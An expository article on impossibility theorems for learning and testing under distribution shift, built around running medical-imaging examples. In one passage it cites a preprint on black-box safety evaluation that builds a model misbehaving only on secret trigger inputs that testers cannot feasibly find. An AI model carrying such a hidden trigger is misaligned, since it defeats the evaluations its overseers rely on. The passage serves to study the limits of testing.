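# Impossibility results for distribution-free testing and learning under distribution shift

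## What does a distribution-free guarantee promise, and what does a shift take away?

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Statistical learning theory studies how far one can trust the rule on those cases. Its best-known guarantees are *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold for every possible distribution of the data, but they require the examples and the new cases to come from the same distribution. In practice the two distributions often differ, for example when a hospital buys software developed on other patients, or when the world changes after the software is tested. This is called *distribution shift*. A family of theorems shows that under distribution shift, no method can guarantee low error, a valid estimate of the error, or reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

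### Guarantees without shift

A program that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" is a *classifier*, a function from inputs to labels. An X-ray with its correct diagnosis is a *labelled sample*, and an X-ray alone is an *unlabelled sample*. The classifier's *error* is the probability that it mislabels a case drawn at random from a given distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) sets out the standard protocol, in which a learner receives labelled samples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution and returns a classifier, which is then applied to new cases from the same distribution with their labels hidden. The *source distribution* S supplies the labelled data, and the *target distribution* T supplies the cases the classifier is used on. Seldin's protocol is the special case in which S and T are the same.

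A learner picks its classifier from a *hypothesis class*, the set of all classifiers it could return. The richer the class, the greater the risk that some bad member fits the examples by luck. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures this richness by the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can label three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on how far the true error can exceed the error on the training sample, valid for every member of the class at once. For lines and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 12 percentage points with 95% confidence.

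*Learning* means choosing a classifier with low error. *Testing* means estimating the error of a given classifier. *Certifying* means issuing a statement such as "the error in use is below 7%", using a procedure that rarely issues a false one, say at most one time in twenty, for any distribution within its declared scope. A procedure that always declines to certify never issues a false statement, but it also gives no information about the error.

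For testing without shift, a very general tool exists. Collect n fresh labelled samples, write down 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality then states that

P( |observed error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin of about 1.358/√n, the same figure that *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives for any performance measure between 0 and 1. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. If a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 films, its true error is estimated to be between 3.6% and 6.4%, and intervals calculated this way miss the true error for at most one test set in twenty. With 100 films, the margin is 13.6 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

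The proof, as Seldin gives it, shows why the bound does not depend on the shape of the distribution. It applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a) to the exponential of λ times the total deviation. Because the samples are independent, the mean of that exponential splits into a product of n factors. Hoeffding's lemma caps each factor at exp(λ²/8) for any variable between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. Setting λ = 4ε then gives exp(−2nε²) for upward deviations, and by symmetry the same bound holds for downward ones. The proof requires independence, so ten thousand films from five hundred patients do not count as ten thousand samples. Seldin notes that one can construct dependent samples whose average does not converge to the true mean.

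An interval that is valid for every distribution is usually wider than one that relies on an approximation. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) contrasts Hoeffding's interval with the Wald interval, which uses the variance seen in the data and is usually shorter. For an observed error of 5% on 10,000 films, the Wald margin is about 0.43 points, a third of Hoeffding's, but its coverage is only approximate. Hoeffding's inequality is most wasteful when failures are rare. In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a test based on the related Chernoff bound needs fewer than 10,000 samples to establish that a failure probability is below 0.00052, while Hoeffding's inequality would need more than five million. Both bounds are distribution-free, so the extra samples are due to the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality rather than a limit on what can be learned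 without assumptions about the distribution.

The test samples also have to be fresh. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example makes no mistakes on its training data, but its error on other data can be anything. A test set stops being fresh, as Seldin insists, if the developers look at the score, change the model and test on the same data again. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the bound for a held-out sample on the condition that the sample is independent of the training data and consists of independent draws from the distribution over which the error is defined.

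Everything below depends on that last condition. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the observed error and the true error on S, because the test films came from S. The bound applies to the error in use only if T equals S, and no number of films from S can establish that.

### Covariate, label and joint shift

A labelled case consists of an input and a label, and S and T can differ in either. Researchers classify shifts by which relation between input and label stays the same.

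In *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose the X-ray classifier errs on 3% of patients under 70 and on 12% of older ones. In a general hospital where 80% of patients are under 70, its overall error is 4.8%. In a geriatric clinic with the proportions reversed, its error is 10.2%, even though the probability of each label given the film is the same in both places. The interval computed from 10,000 general-hospital films, roughly 3.4% to 6.2%, remains correct for the general hospital but gives no useful information about the error at the clinic. Redko and colleagues describe covariate shift as the case where both distributions share a single labelling function.

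Under *label shift*, the labels change in frequency, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a winter epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 5% to 30%, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before. The correct reading of a given X-ray still changes. If a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, a patient whose X-ray shows it has about a 34% chance of having pneumonia before the epidemic and an 81% chance during it.

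Under *joint shift*, both of these conditional distributions may change. A new virus might bring younger patients to the hospital and also leave a faint haze on the lungs that radiologists used to dismiss. The mix of films then changes, the same film implies a different probability of disease, and the disease looks different on film.

### The two-world argument

Proving that a task is impossible means ruling out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) reduces this problem to telling hypotheses apart, and the simplest version needs only two hypotheses, each describing a possible world. Statisticians call this version Le Cam's two-point method, though *two-world argument* is more descriptive. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes it as finding two "well-separated parameter values" whose observations are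 nearly indistinguishable. Any method depends only on what it observes, so it must behave almost identically in both worlds, and an answer that is right in one is wrong in the other.

Making "nearly indistinguishable" exact requires a distance between distributions. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

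The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same observation. (Redko and colleagues use a version twice as large.) Suppose a fair coin toss chooses P or Q, and someone must guess which was chosen from one observation drawn from it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* proves in a few lines, the best strategy is to name the distribution under which the observation is more likely, and this guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1, so the best guess after one toss is wrong 45% of the time.

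The two-point bound carries this over from guessing to estimating. Suppose the quantity of interest, such as the error in use, equals 0 in one world and Δ in the other (adding the same constant to both changes nothing). Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint on testing AI systems, gives the bound with a short proof:

average error of any estimate ≥ (Δ/4) · (1 − TV),

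where TV is the distance between the observations in the two worlds and the average runs over a fair coin toss between them. Read any estimate below Δ/2 as a vote for the first world and any other as a vote for the second. A vote for the wrong world means that the estimate is off by at least Δ/2. Wrong votes occur with probability at least ½(1 − TV), because voting is just a way of playing the guessing game. Multiplying gives the bound, and since an average cannot exceed the larger of its terms, every method has at least this much error in one of the two worlds. Where the answer is simply right or wrong, *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives the corresponding figure of ½(1 − TV).

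In this simplified example, a shift creates the two worlds. The source hospital treats only adults, and the classifier errs on 5% of them. In use, 20% of the films come from infants, and the classifier labels all of those "no pneumonia". That label is right for every infant in world A and wrong for every infant in world B. The error in use is therefore 4% in world A and 24% in world B, a gap of 20 points.

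Labelled films from S contain no infants, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. Unlabelled films from T do contain infants, but they also look the same in both worlds, because only the hidden diagnoses differ. Hence TV = 0 for any number of films of either sort, and the bound gives an average error of at least 5 points for any estimate of the classifier's error in use. The smallest achievable average error is in fact 10 points, because the observations are identical in both worlds and the distances from any one estimate to 4% and to 24% add up to at least 20 points. The constant answer "14%" attains this minimum.

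The same pair of worlds shows why the other two tasks, learning and certification, also fail. A learner that never sees a labelled infant must still label those films, and whichever label it chooses, it is wrong on 20% of all cases in one of the worlds. A certifier should output "error below 10%" in world A, where the statement is true. But the data look the same in world B, where it is false, so the certifier outputs it just as often there. To keep its guarantee, it can therefore output the statement at most one time in twenty in either world.

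Assuming covariate shift rules out neither world, because within each world one labelling rule covers both adults and infants. Theorems on learning for a new distribution without its labels refine this construction, mostly by adding assumptions and finding a pair of worlds that satisfies them too. An assumption helps only if it rules out one of the worlds, for instance by requiring that infants' films carry the same label as the adult films they most resemble. World B may be far-fetched, and a person with good grounds for thinking so can reasonably act on them, but those grounds come from medicine and cannot come from the films of S.

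### Three kinds of negative result

In the infant example *no amount of data suffices*, because the distance between the observations is exactly zero and more samples of the same kind leave it at zero. Only an assumption or a different kind of data, such as a few labelled infants, can help.

Other results show that a task *needs too much data*. Suppose one source film in a thousand comes from an infant, with its correct diagnosis attached. The total variation distance between the worlds is then 0.001 for a single labelled sample. For m independent samples, 1 − TV is at least (1 − 0.001)^m, a step that both Srivastava and *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) use. The two-point floor of 5 points falls to 4.5 after a hundred samples, 1.8 after a thousand, and nearly zero after ten thousand. So the task here needs a finite amount of data, and that amount depends on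 how rare the decisive cases are in the source data. The arithmetic of testing for rare failures builds on this calculation.

Variety, like rarity, can make the required sample impractically large. If patients are described by 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are over a billion possible combinations. If nothing links the label of one combination to that of the next, a million samples reveal the labels of fewer than one in a thousand. Small differences between distributions also take many samples to detect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of n measurements from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean either 0 or 1/n. Total variation is awkward to compute for such problems, so the text bounds it by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that adds up over independent samples. For n = 10,000, the total variation is 0.007 or less, and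 the best guess of the mean is wrong at least 49.6% of the time. If the two means stay fixed while n grows, the data eventually distinguish them. Redko and colleagues sort the hardness results on domain adaptation, the field that carries classifiers from S to T, under these two headings, impossibility and sample complexity.

Finally, a task may *need too much computation*. The observations that would settle the question exist, but no feasible algorithm can find them. Srivastava constructs a model that misbehaves only on inputs matching a secret pattern, and a target distribution made up entirely of such inputs. If the pattern has n bits, a random guess matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and doing much better would require inverting a function that cryptographers believe nobody can invert in reasonable time without the key. Unlike the infant example, a result of this kind depends on an unproven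 cryptographic assumption and on limits to the tester's access. Srivastava notes that the barrier disappears once the tester can evaluate the secret function on inputs they choose.

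## Can a learner succeed on a new distribution when it has no labels from it?

Every learner fails on the infants' films because nothing ties their labels to those of the adults' films. The oldest result of this kind, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, applies even without distribution shift. It concerns the case where nothing ties the label of any input to the label of any other. In a simple version, there are N equally likely inputs, each labelled by a fair coin toss, and a learner receives m labelled samples. On an input outside its sample, any guess is wrong with probability ½, and a fresh input falls outside the sample with probability at least 1 − m/N. The average error is therefore at least ½(1 − m/N). Since this is an average over all labellings, every learner has some labelling on which its error is at least this large. For the earlier case of 30 yes-or-no attributes and a million samples,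 that means an error of at least 49.95%.

The usual solution is a hypothesis class of small VC dimension. For example, *threshold classifiers* read a single score and assign label 1 below some cut-off and label 0 at or above it. If the true rule is a threshold, a sample narrows the cut-off to the gap between the highest score with label 1 and the lowest score with label 0. With 1,000 samples, that gap contains on average at most about 0.2% of the source distribution, whatever the distribution is. A learner that puts its cut-off anywhere in the gap therefore has at most that much error on average, regardless of the number of possible scores.

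But the 0.2% is a probability under S, and inputs from the target distribution T may all fall inside the gap, where either label is consistent with the class. The learner can also fail because no single threshold fits both distributions, even if a different threshold fits each one perfectly. A small class limits how labels can vary across inputs, but this helps on T only if the same member of the class is good on both distributions and has been tested on data from S in the region that matters for T.

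### An upper bound with two conditions

A positive result from 2006, by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer, Koby Crammer and Fernando Pereira, turns these two requirements into numbers. The first is the *discrepancy* between the input distributions. Take any two classifiers h and h′ from the class H, find the inputs on which they disagree, and compare the probability of those inputs under S and under T. The discrepancy d is twice the largest difference that any pair produces:

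d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |.

The second number is the *joint error* λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H attains:

λ = min over h in H of [ err_S(h) + err_T(h) ].

The bound then holds for every h in H:

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ.

(Papers differ on the factor of two. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, leaves out both the 2 and the ½, which comes to the same thing.)

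To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or h and h* disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). Replacing T with S in the second term changes it by at most ½d, by the definition of the discrepancy. If h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

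At the hospital with the infants, the probability of any set of films differs from its source probability by at most the infants' share, 0.20, so ½d is at most 0.20 for any class. With a source error of 5%, the bound on the target error is 25% plus λ. The true error is 24% if the infants are ill.

The discrepancy d depends on the class as well as on the distributions. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the class contains only the constant classifiers "always 0" and "always 1", the discrepancy between any two distributions is zero, while if it contains all classifiers, the discrepancy is positive whenever the distributions differ. For a class of finite VC dimension, a learner can estimate d from unlabelled samples of S and T, but it cannot estimate λ from them. Redko and colleagues list λ as the non-estimable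 term of the bound, and measuring it usually takes at least some labelled target data.

When d and λ are both small, the learner does not have to adapt. It can train on S as if there were no shift, and Ben-David describes such guarantees as showing when domain adaptation is "not needed". These guarantees leave open whether a learner that studies the unlabelled target inputs before choosing a classifier could succeed with only one of the two conditions. Assuming covariate shift might be expected to make up for the missing condition.

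### Neither condition is dispensable

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a learner cannot, in general, succeed on a new distribution without labels from it. Their learner receives m labelled samples from the source distribution S and n unlabelled samples from the new distribution T. It may process them in any way and output any classifier, inside or outside the hypothesis class H.

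Their first theorem assumes covariate shift and a small λ but places no limit on the discrepancy. It applies to any class that contains, on some part of the input space, at least three nested rules, where each rule assigns label 1 to every point the previous one does and to some others. Thresholds qualify, and so do linear classifiers in higher dimensions. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes m and n, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and has λ ≤ ε, but the learner's target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

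The second theorem assumes covariate shift and a discrepancy of at most ε but places no bound on λ, and it reaches the same conclusion. It applies whenever the VC dimension of the class is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, so it covers every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite input space.

The source distribution and the target inputs are fixed before the learner is chosen, and only the target labels depend on the learner. The proofs use just two candidate labellings, so this is again a two-world argument.

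The proof of the second theorem places 2n points on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, …, 2n − 1, where n counts points from here on. The source distribution S is uniform on the odd positions, which all have label 0. The target distribution T is uniform on the even positions, which all have label 0 in one world and label 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no position occurs under both S and T, so no position has two different labels.

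Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even positions in any interval differ by at most one. The interval's probabilities under S and T therefore differ by at most 1/n, which makes the discrepancy 2/n. In the world where the even positions carry label 1, a cut-off just above position 0 gets every source point and one target point right, for a joint error of 1 − 1/n. Moving the cut-off past the next odd and even positions adds one source error and removes one target error, so no threshold does better and λ = 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the discrepancy is 0.02 and λ is 0.99. Ben-David and colleagues give both quantities only approximately, in terms of the spacing between points. The constant classifier "always 0" has no source error and a target error of 1, which equals the upper bound of 0 + 0.01 + 0.99.

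Each data set has the same probability in both worlds. Any classifier the learner returns labels each even position correctly in one world and wrongly in the other, so its two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is ½ or more. Since this holds for every data set, the learner's probabilities of failing in the two worlds add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. More data would not help, nor would full knowledge of S and of the target inputs.

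It is reasonable to guess that the even positions have label 0, because all their neighbours do. This guess assumes that nearby inputs tend to share a label, which is not part of the covariate shift assumption. The theorem shows only that covariate shift and a small discrepancy do not justify the guess by themselves. Adding a smoothness condition is one of several ways around the impossibility result, and the transfer exponents of later work are another.

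### Reweighting can rescue or ruin

The standard way to use unlabelled target data is *reweighting*. The learner weights the labelled source examples so that they resemble the target inputs, then trains on the weighted sample. In 2009, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed choosing the weights by linear programming to minimize the discrepancy. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks that look the same to the learner. This method turns total failure into success on one task and success into total failure on the other.

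In a numerical example of the construction, source scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Scores below 0.97 carry label 1, scores from 0.97 to 0.99 carry label 0, and scores above 0.99 carry label 1 again. The target distribution contains only scores above 0.99. In a source sample of 100,000, about 97,000 scores fall in the first range, 2,000 in the second and 1,000 in the third. A threshold classifier assigns label 1 below its cut-off and label 0 above it, so it cannot get all three ranges right. A cut-off at 0.97 misclassifies the top 1,000 cases, and a cut-off at 1 misclassifies the middle 2,000. Ordinary training therefore picks 0.97, which mislabels every target input as 0.

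Suppose first that the target inputs have label 1, like the source inputs with the same scores. Ordinary training is then wrong on every target case. Reweighting moves all the weight to the top 1,000 source cases, sets the cut-off at 1, and makes no mistakes. If the target inputs have label 0 instead, ordinary training has no target error and reweighting is wrong every time. The joint error is 0.02 in the first task and 0.01 in the second, and the discrepancy is 1.98 in both, close to its maximum of 2.

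The second task violates covariate shift, since the same score has label 1 under S and label 0 under T. One could object that reweighting was only meant for covariate shift. Combining this construction with the odd and even points answers the objection and proves the first theorem. Above 0.99, let S use only the odd positions of a fine grid and T only the even ones. No score now occurs under both distributions, so covariate shift holds whether the even positions have label 1 or label 0. No threshold can separate the odd positions from the even ones, so minimising the discrepancy still puts weight on the top source cases. This weighting helps if the even positions have label 1 and hurts if they have label 0. Since λ is at most 0.02 in both cases, we still cannot tell which label they have even if we assume that some threshold does well on S and T together.

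Small discrepancy and small λ together suffice for learning, by the 2006 bound. Covariate shift cannot replace either condition and adds nothing once both hold, so Ben-David and colleagues called it "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. That is a little too strong for the original reweighting example, where S and T overlap. Reweighting succeeds there because covariate shift makes the labels of the top source cases informative about T. The assumption is useless in the proofs because the two distributions never share an input.

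### What if the two distributions overlap?

Both theorems seem to depend on the odd condition that no target input ever occurs in the source data. Real source data usually contain at least some cases like those met in use. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving every target input a very small probability under S would not change the phenomenon. This is true for any fixed sample size. But if that probability stays fixed while the source sample grows, the decisive labels eventually appear in the sample, and covariate shift makes them valid for T. With overlap, then, the theorems show only that learning needs too much source data, not that no amount would suffice. The amount needed depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under T than under S.

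Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the required amount can be enormous even when the density ratio is small. Ben-David states the theorem exactly. Let X be a finite set of inputs. There is a class of VC dimension 1 such that no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ (for ε + δ < ½) if

source samples + target samples < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ).

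This holds even though covariate shift is assumed, no input is more than twice as likely under T as under S, and the class contains a classifier with no target error. For ε = δ = 0.1 and a million possible inputs, 774 samples are too few. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, the threshold rises to about 870 trillion. Without a shift, a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier needs a few dozen labelled samples for the same guarantee.

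A simple construction meets all these conditions. Divide the N inputs at random into two halves, one with label 1 and the other with label 0. The source distribution is uniform over all N inputs, and the target distribution is uniform over one of the halves. The class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", one of which is perfect on the target. The learner merely has to find out which half the target inputs come from, a single yes-or-no question. But a labelled source input helps only if the same input also turns up in the target sample. A given source sample and a given target sample coincide with probability 1/N, so 300 source and 400 target samples from a million inputs produce 0.12 matches on average. In almost nine cases out of ten there is no match, and the learner can do little more than toss a coin. (The discrepancy is 0 here, because the two constant classifiers disagree everywhere,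 and λ is ½. The construction is thus also an instance of small discrepancy with large λ, this time with overlap.)

The same arithmetic explains the paper's positive results. One match is enough to answer the question, and the expected number of matches is the product of the two sample sizes divided by N, so the learner can trade labelled source samples for unlabelled target samples. With only 20 labelled source samples and 150,000 unlabelled target samples, it finds a match about 94% of the time. Ben-David and Urner identify settings with almost matching upper bounds, where most of the large sample can be unlabelled and the learner needs only as many labels as the VC dimension ordinarily requires. This helps because unlabelled target data are often far cheaper than labels, but the total sample size still grows with the number of inputs.

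A bounded density ratio is far more useful if the learner knows something about the source task. Under covariate shift, if no input is more than C times as likely under T as under S, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong are also at most C times as likely, so

err_T(h) ≤ C · err_S(h).

If the class contains a perfect classifier for the source, ordinary training can make the source error arbitrarily small, which makes the target error small too, so the learner needs no target data. In the construction with the two halves, the class fits the target perfectly but has an error of ½ on the source, and multiplying by C = 2 gives a bound of 1. Ben-David notes more generally that the inequality can become meaningless when labels are noisy or the class fits the source imperfectly. In the original reweighting example, the density ratio is 100 and the best threshold has a source error of 1%, so the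 bound is 100%, and the target error does reach 100%.

Some tasks also require unlabelled target data even when S and T overlap well. For example, the learner may have to return a classifier from a particular class, such as a linear rule that a doctor can read. If no linear rule fits everywhere, several may be equally good on S. Which of them is best on T depends on where the target inputs are concentrated, and the learner cannot determine this from source data. Ben-David describes a two-stage remedy in which the learner first labels the target inputs with a flexible method, such as copying the label of the nearest source sample, and then trains the linear rule on those labels. The first stage again needs nearby inputs to share labels.

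Labels from several sources raise a related difficulty. Suppose one hospital supplies a classifier that is always right on adults and always wrong on infants, another supplies one that does the reverse, and the target is a mixture of both groups. Averaging the two outputs gives ½ on every film, whatever the right answer. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved in 2008, as Redko and colleagues recount, that such fixed averages can have a target loss of ½ even when each classifier makes no errors on its own source. Weighting each classifier by how likely the film is at its hospital keeps the target loss no larger than the worst source loss. This bound depends on the mixture assumption, which guarantees that labelled data from at least one source cover each target input.

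### Making the two distributions look alike

The 2006 bound inspired much of the practical work on domain adaptation. A neural network first converts each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then uses that to predict the label. One can train the first part of the network so that source and target inputs have nearly the same distribution of representations, and train the second part to have low source error. In the domain-adversarial neural network of Ganin and colleagues (2016), a second network is trained to distinguish source from target representations, while the first part of the original network is trained to prevent this. This training lowers the first two terms of the bound, the source error and the discrepancy, but its objective does not include the third term, λ.

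Zhao and colleagues gave an example in which this procedure achieves everything it aims for but misclassifies every target input. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it. Suppose the representation adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly, but the source labels are now 1 in the upper half and the target labels are 1 in the lower half. Every classifier that uses this representation is therefore right on one distribution exactly where it is wrong on the other. Its two errors add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to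 1, and a learner without target labels cannot detect the change.

That example requires an unlucky representation. A second result of the paper holds for every representation, provided that the labels have different frequencies under S and T. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Write D_labels for this distance between the source and target label frequencies and D_rep for the distance between the two distributions of representations. If D_labels is at least D_rep, then

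err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_rep)².

In the winter epidemic, pneumonia rises from 5% to 30%, and the formula gives a joint error of at least 4.3% if the representations match perfectly. A direct count raises this lower bound to 25%. If the representations match, the classifier predicts pneumonia at the same rate under S and T. The gaps between that rate and the two true rates add up to at least 25 points. The error on each distribution is at least as large as its gap, so the two errors add up to at least 25%. A classifier with 1% source error therefore has at least 24% target error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest, and in their example with the shifted intervals it gives 0 where the joint error is 1.

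They also trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer digit recognition between three image data sets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN). In all four tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Digit frequencies differ across the three data sets, so the decline is consistent with the theorem. This does not show that the frequencies caused the decline, since a representation can also mix up the classes, as in the interval example. However, they saw similar curves on data sets they had deliberately unbalanced.

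They prove an upper bound that replaces λ with the average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules. This disagreement is zero under covariate shift, so they conclude that matching the input distributions and keeping the source error low is enough. The odd and even points with opposite labels are a counterexample if the class consists of thresholds. Covariate shift holds, the source error of "always 0" is zero, and the distributions differ by at most 0.01 on any interval, yet the target error is 1. The lemma behind the bound covers only pairs of functions inside the class, so the class has to contain the true labelling rule. Adding the alternating rule to the class raises the discrepancy between the odd and even points to its maximum, which makes the bound correct but uninformative.

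### Averaging over tasks instead of fearing the worst

All the negative theorems so far assume the labelling that hurts the learner most, but real tasks may not be that unfavourable. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average. It assumes that the source inputs, the target inputs and the labelling rule are drawn together from a known probability distribution π over tasks, and it measures a learner by its average target error. Covariate shift holds in every task.

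The best possible learner is then easy to describe. It starts from π, discards the labelling rules that contradict the labelled source samples, and updates the probabilities of the others in the light of all the data. For each target input it adds up the probabilities of the rules that assign each label, and it outputs the most probable label. If ρ(y | x) is the resulting probability of label y for input x, the learner's expected error is

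1 − average over x from T of [ max over y of ρ(y | x) ].

Even this learner can do badly when the data leave ρ close to uniform. Dong and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the average entropy of ρ over the target inputs, which they call *posterior target label uncertainty*, U. For two labels, every learner's expected error on a given data set is at least U²/4 plus the square of the best possible error. For k > 2 labels, it is at least (U − 1)/log(k − 1). If ten labels remain equally likely for every input, the bound is 73%, while the true minimum error is 90%. One can estimate U from the unlabelled target sample, given π.

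In one of their examples, inputs lie on a circle, and the labelling rule is a straight line through the centre at a random angle, with label 1 on one side. The source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, each target point has the opposite label to the source point directly across the centre, so the best learner makes no errors. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the line crosses it half of the time. When it does, the source has only one label and doesn't reveal the angle, so the best learner cuts the target in the middle and gets 25% of it wrong on average. In this case U is about 0.72 bits, and the lower bound on the error is 19%. Over all angles, the average error for the neighbouring quarter is 12.5%. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move S to turn it into T, is larger for the opposite quarter, so it wrongly ranks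 that task as the harder one.

The best achievable error also depends on which distribution is the source. If the source covers the two arcs that the line can cross and the target covers the rest of the circle, the source data determine the line and the best error is zero. If the source and target are swapped, the best error is 25%. The discrepancy is the same in both cases because it uses an absolute difference.

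Their most instructive example has maximal discrepancy and an optimal error of zero. The source inputs lie on a vertical line segment through the origin, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment to its right, at an unknown height. In every task that π allows, the boundary between the labels runs from the origin through the midpoint of the target segment. The learner can find that midpoint, and hence the boundary, from unlabelled target inputs, and it can work out which side has label 1 from a single labelled source point away from the origin. Unlabelled target inputs can therefore make up for the lack of target labels, provided that the learner knows beforehand how the position of the inputs relates to the labelling rule.

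π contains that knowledge, and the learner has to get π from somewhere. For the infants' films, suppose π gives a 99% probability to the world in which all the infants are healthy. The best learner labels them all "no pneumonia", and its errors on infants average 0.2% of all films. This figure is only as reliable as the 99%, which the learner cannot check using the available films.

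## Can a learner test whether its training data still apply?

The learners in the impossibility theorems must return a classifier whatever data they receive. A more cautious learner could first compare the unlabelled target inputs with the source inputs and decline to answer if they differ. This would work for the infants' films, because a fifth of the target films look like nothing in the source data, but other shifts are much harder to detect.

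### Comparing the two input distributions

Suppose an input can take k values, all equally likely under S. T is either identical to S or uniform over an unknown half of the values. The second case is a large shift, with a total variation distance of ½ between S and T. A tester receives n inputs from T and has to tell the two cases apart.

A single input provides no evidence of a change, since any value may belong to the surviving half. The only evidence comes from *collisions*, pairs of inputs with the same value. The n inputs form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/k if nothing has changed and 2/k if half of the values have disappeared. With n = 10√k, the expected number of collisions is about 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so counting collisions is enough to distinguish them. With n far below √k, there is probably no collision in either case. When there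 is none, the sample is a random list of n different values, with the same distribution in both cases. This is another two-world argument, in which the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations is at most n²/k.

Testing uniformity over k values therefore takes about √k inputs. Testing whether T equals some other known distribution takes at most the same order of inputs, while comparing two unknown distributions takes on the order of k^(2/3). With 100 yes-or-no features, k is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so √k is about 10¹⁵ and k^(2/3) is about 10²⁰. Even with samples of a trillion target inputs, the distance between the distributions of shifted and unshifted samples is less than one in a million. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of unshifted samples therefore raises an alarm on at most 5.0001% of shifted ones.

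Practical shift detectors compare summaries instead, such as the frequency of each feature. With 10,000 target inputs, a detector can simultaneously estimate all 100 frequencies to within about 2 percentage points, which is enough to detect that a clinic has many more old patients. It would not detect that a random half of the possible inputs had disappeared, because every frequency would still be almost exactly 50%. A result of "no shift" therefore means that the detector found no change in the quantities it compares. That may be enough for the user if the classifier's error cannot rise without a change in those quantities.

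The discrepancy is a natural candidate for such a quantity, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the VC dimension instead of with √k. But Stavropoulos points out in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so probably no algorithm can always do it in reasonable time when there are many features.

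### A learner that may reject

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proposed a less ambitious goal. The learner receives labelled samples from the source S and unlabelled samples from the target T, then either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier h. It only has to establish either that T differs from S, by rejecting, or that h has low target error, by accepting. If both are true, it may do either, and this freedom makes efficient algorithms possible.

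In the simplest setting, the learner knows the input distribution of S, and a single rule from a known class labels both distributions, so λ = 0. For a permitted error ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must satisfy two conditions:

- *Soundness*: for every T, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the learner either rejects or returns a classifier with target error at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if T has the same input distribution as S, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

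Soundness holds for any target inputs. The failure probability δ is taken over all runs, including those in which the learner rejects, so with δ = 5%, a learner that accepts only 5% of the samples from some target distribution may be wrong every time it accepts. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it applies only when the two input distributions are identical. If they differ at all, the learner may reject every time.

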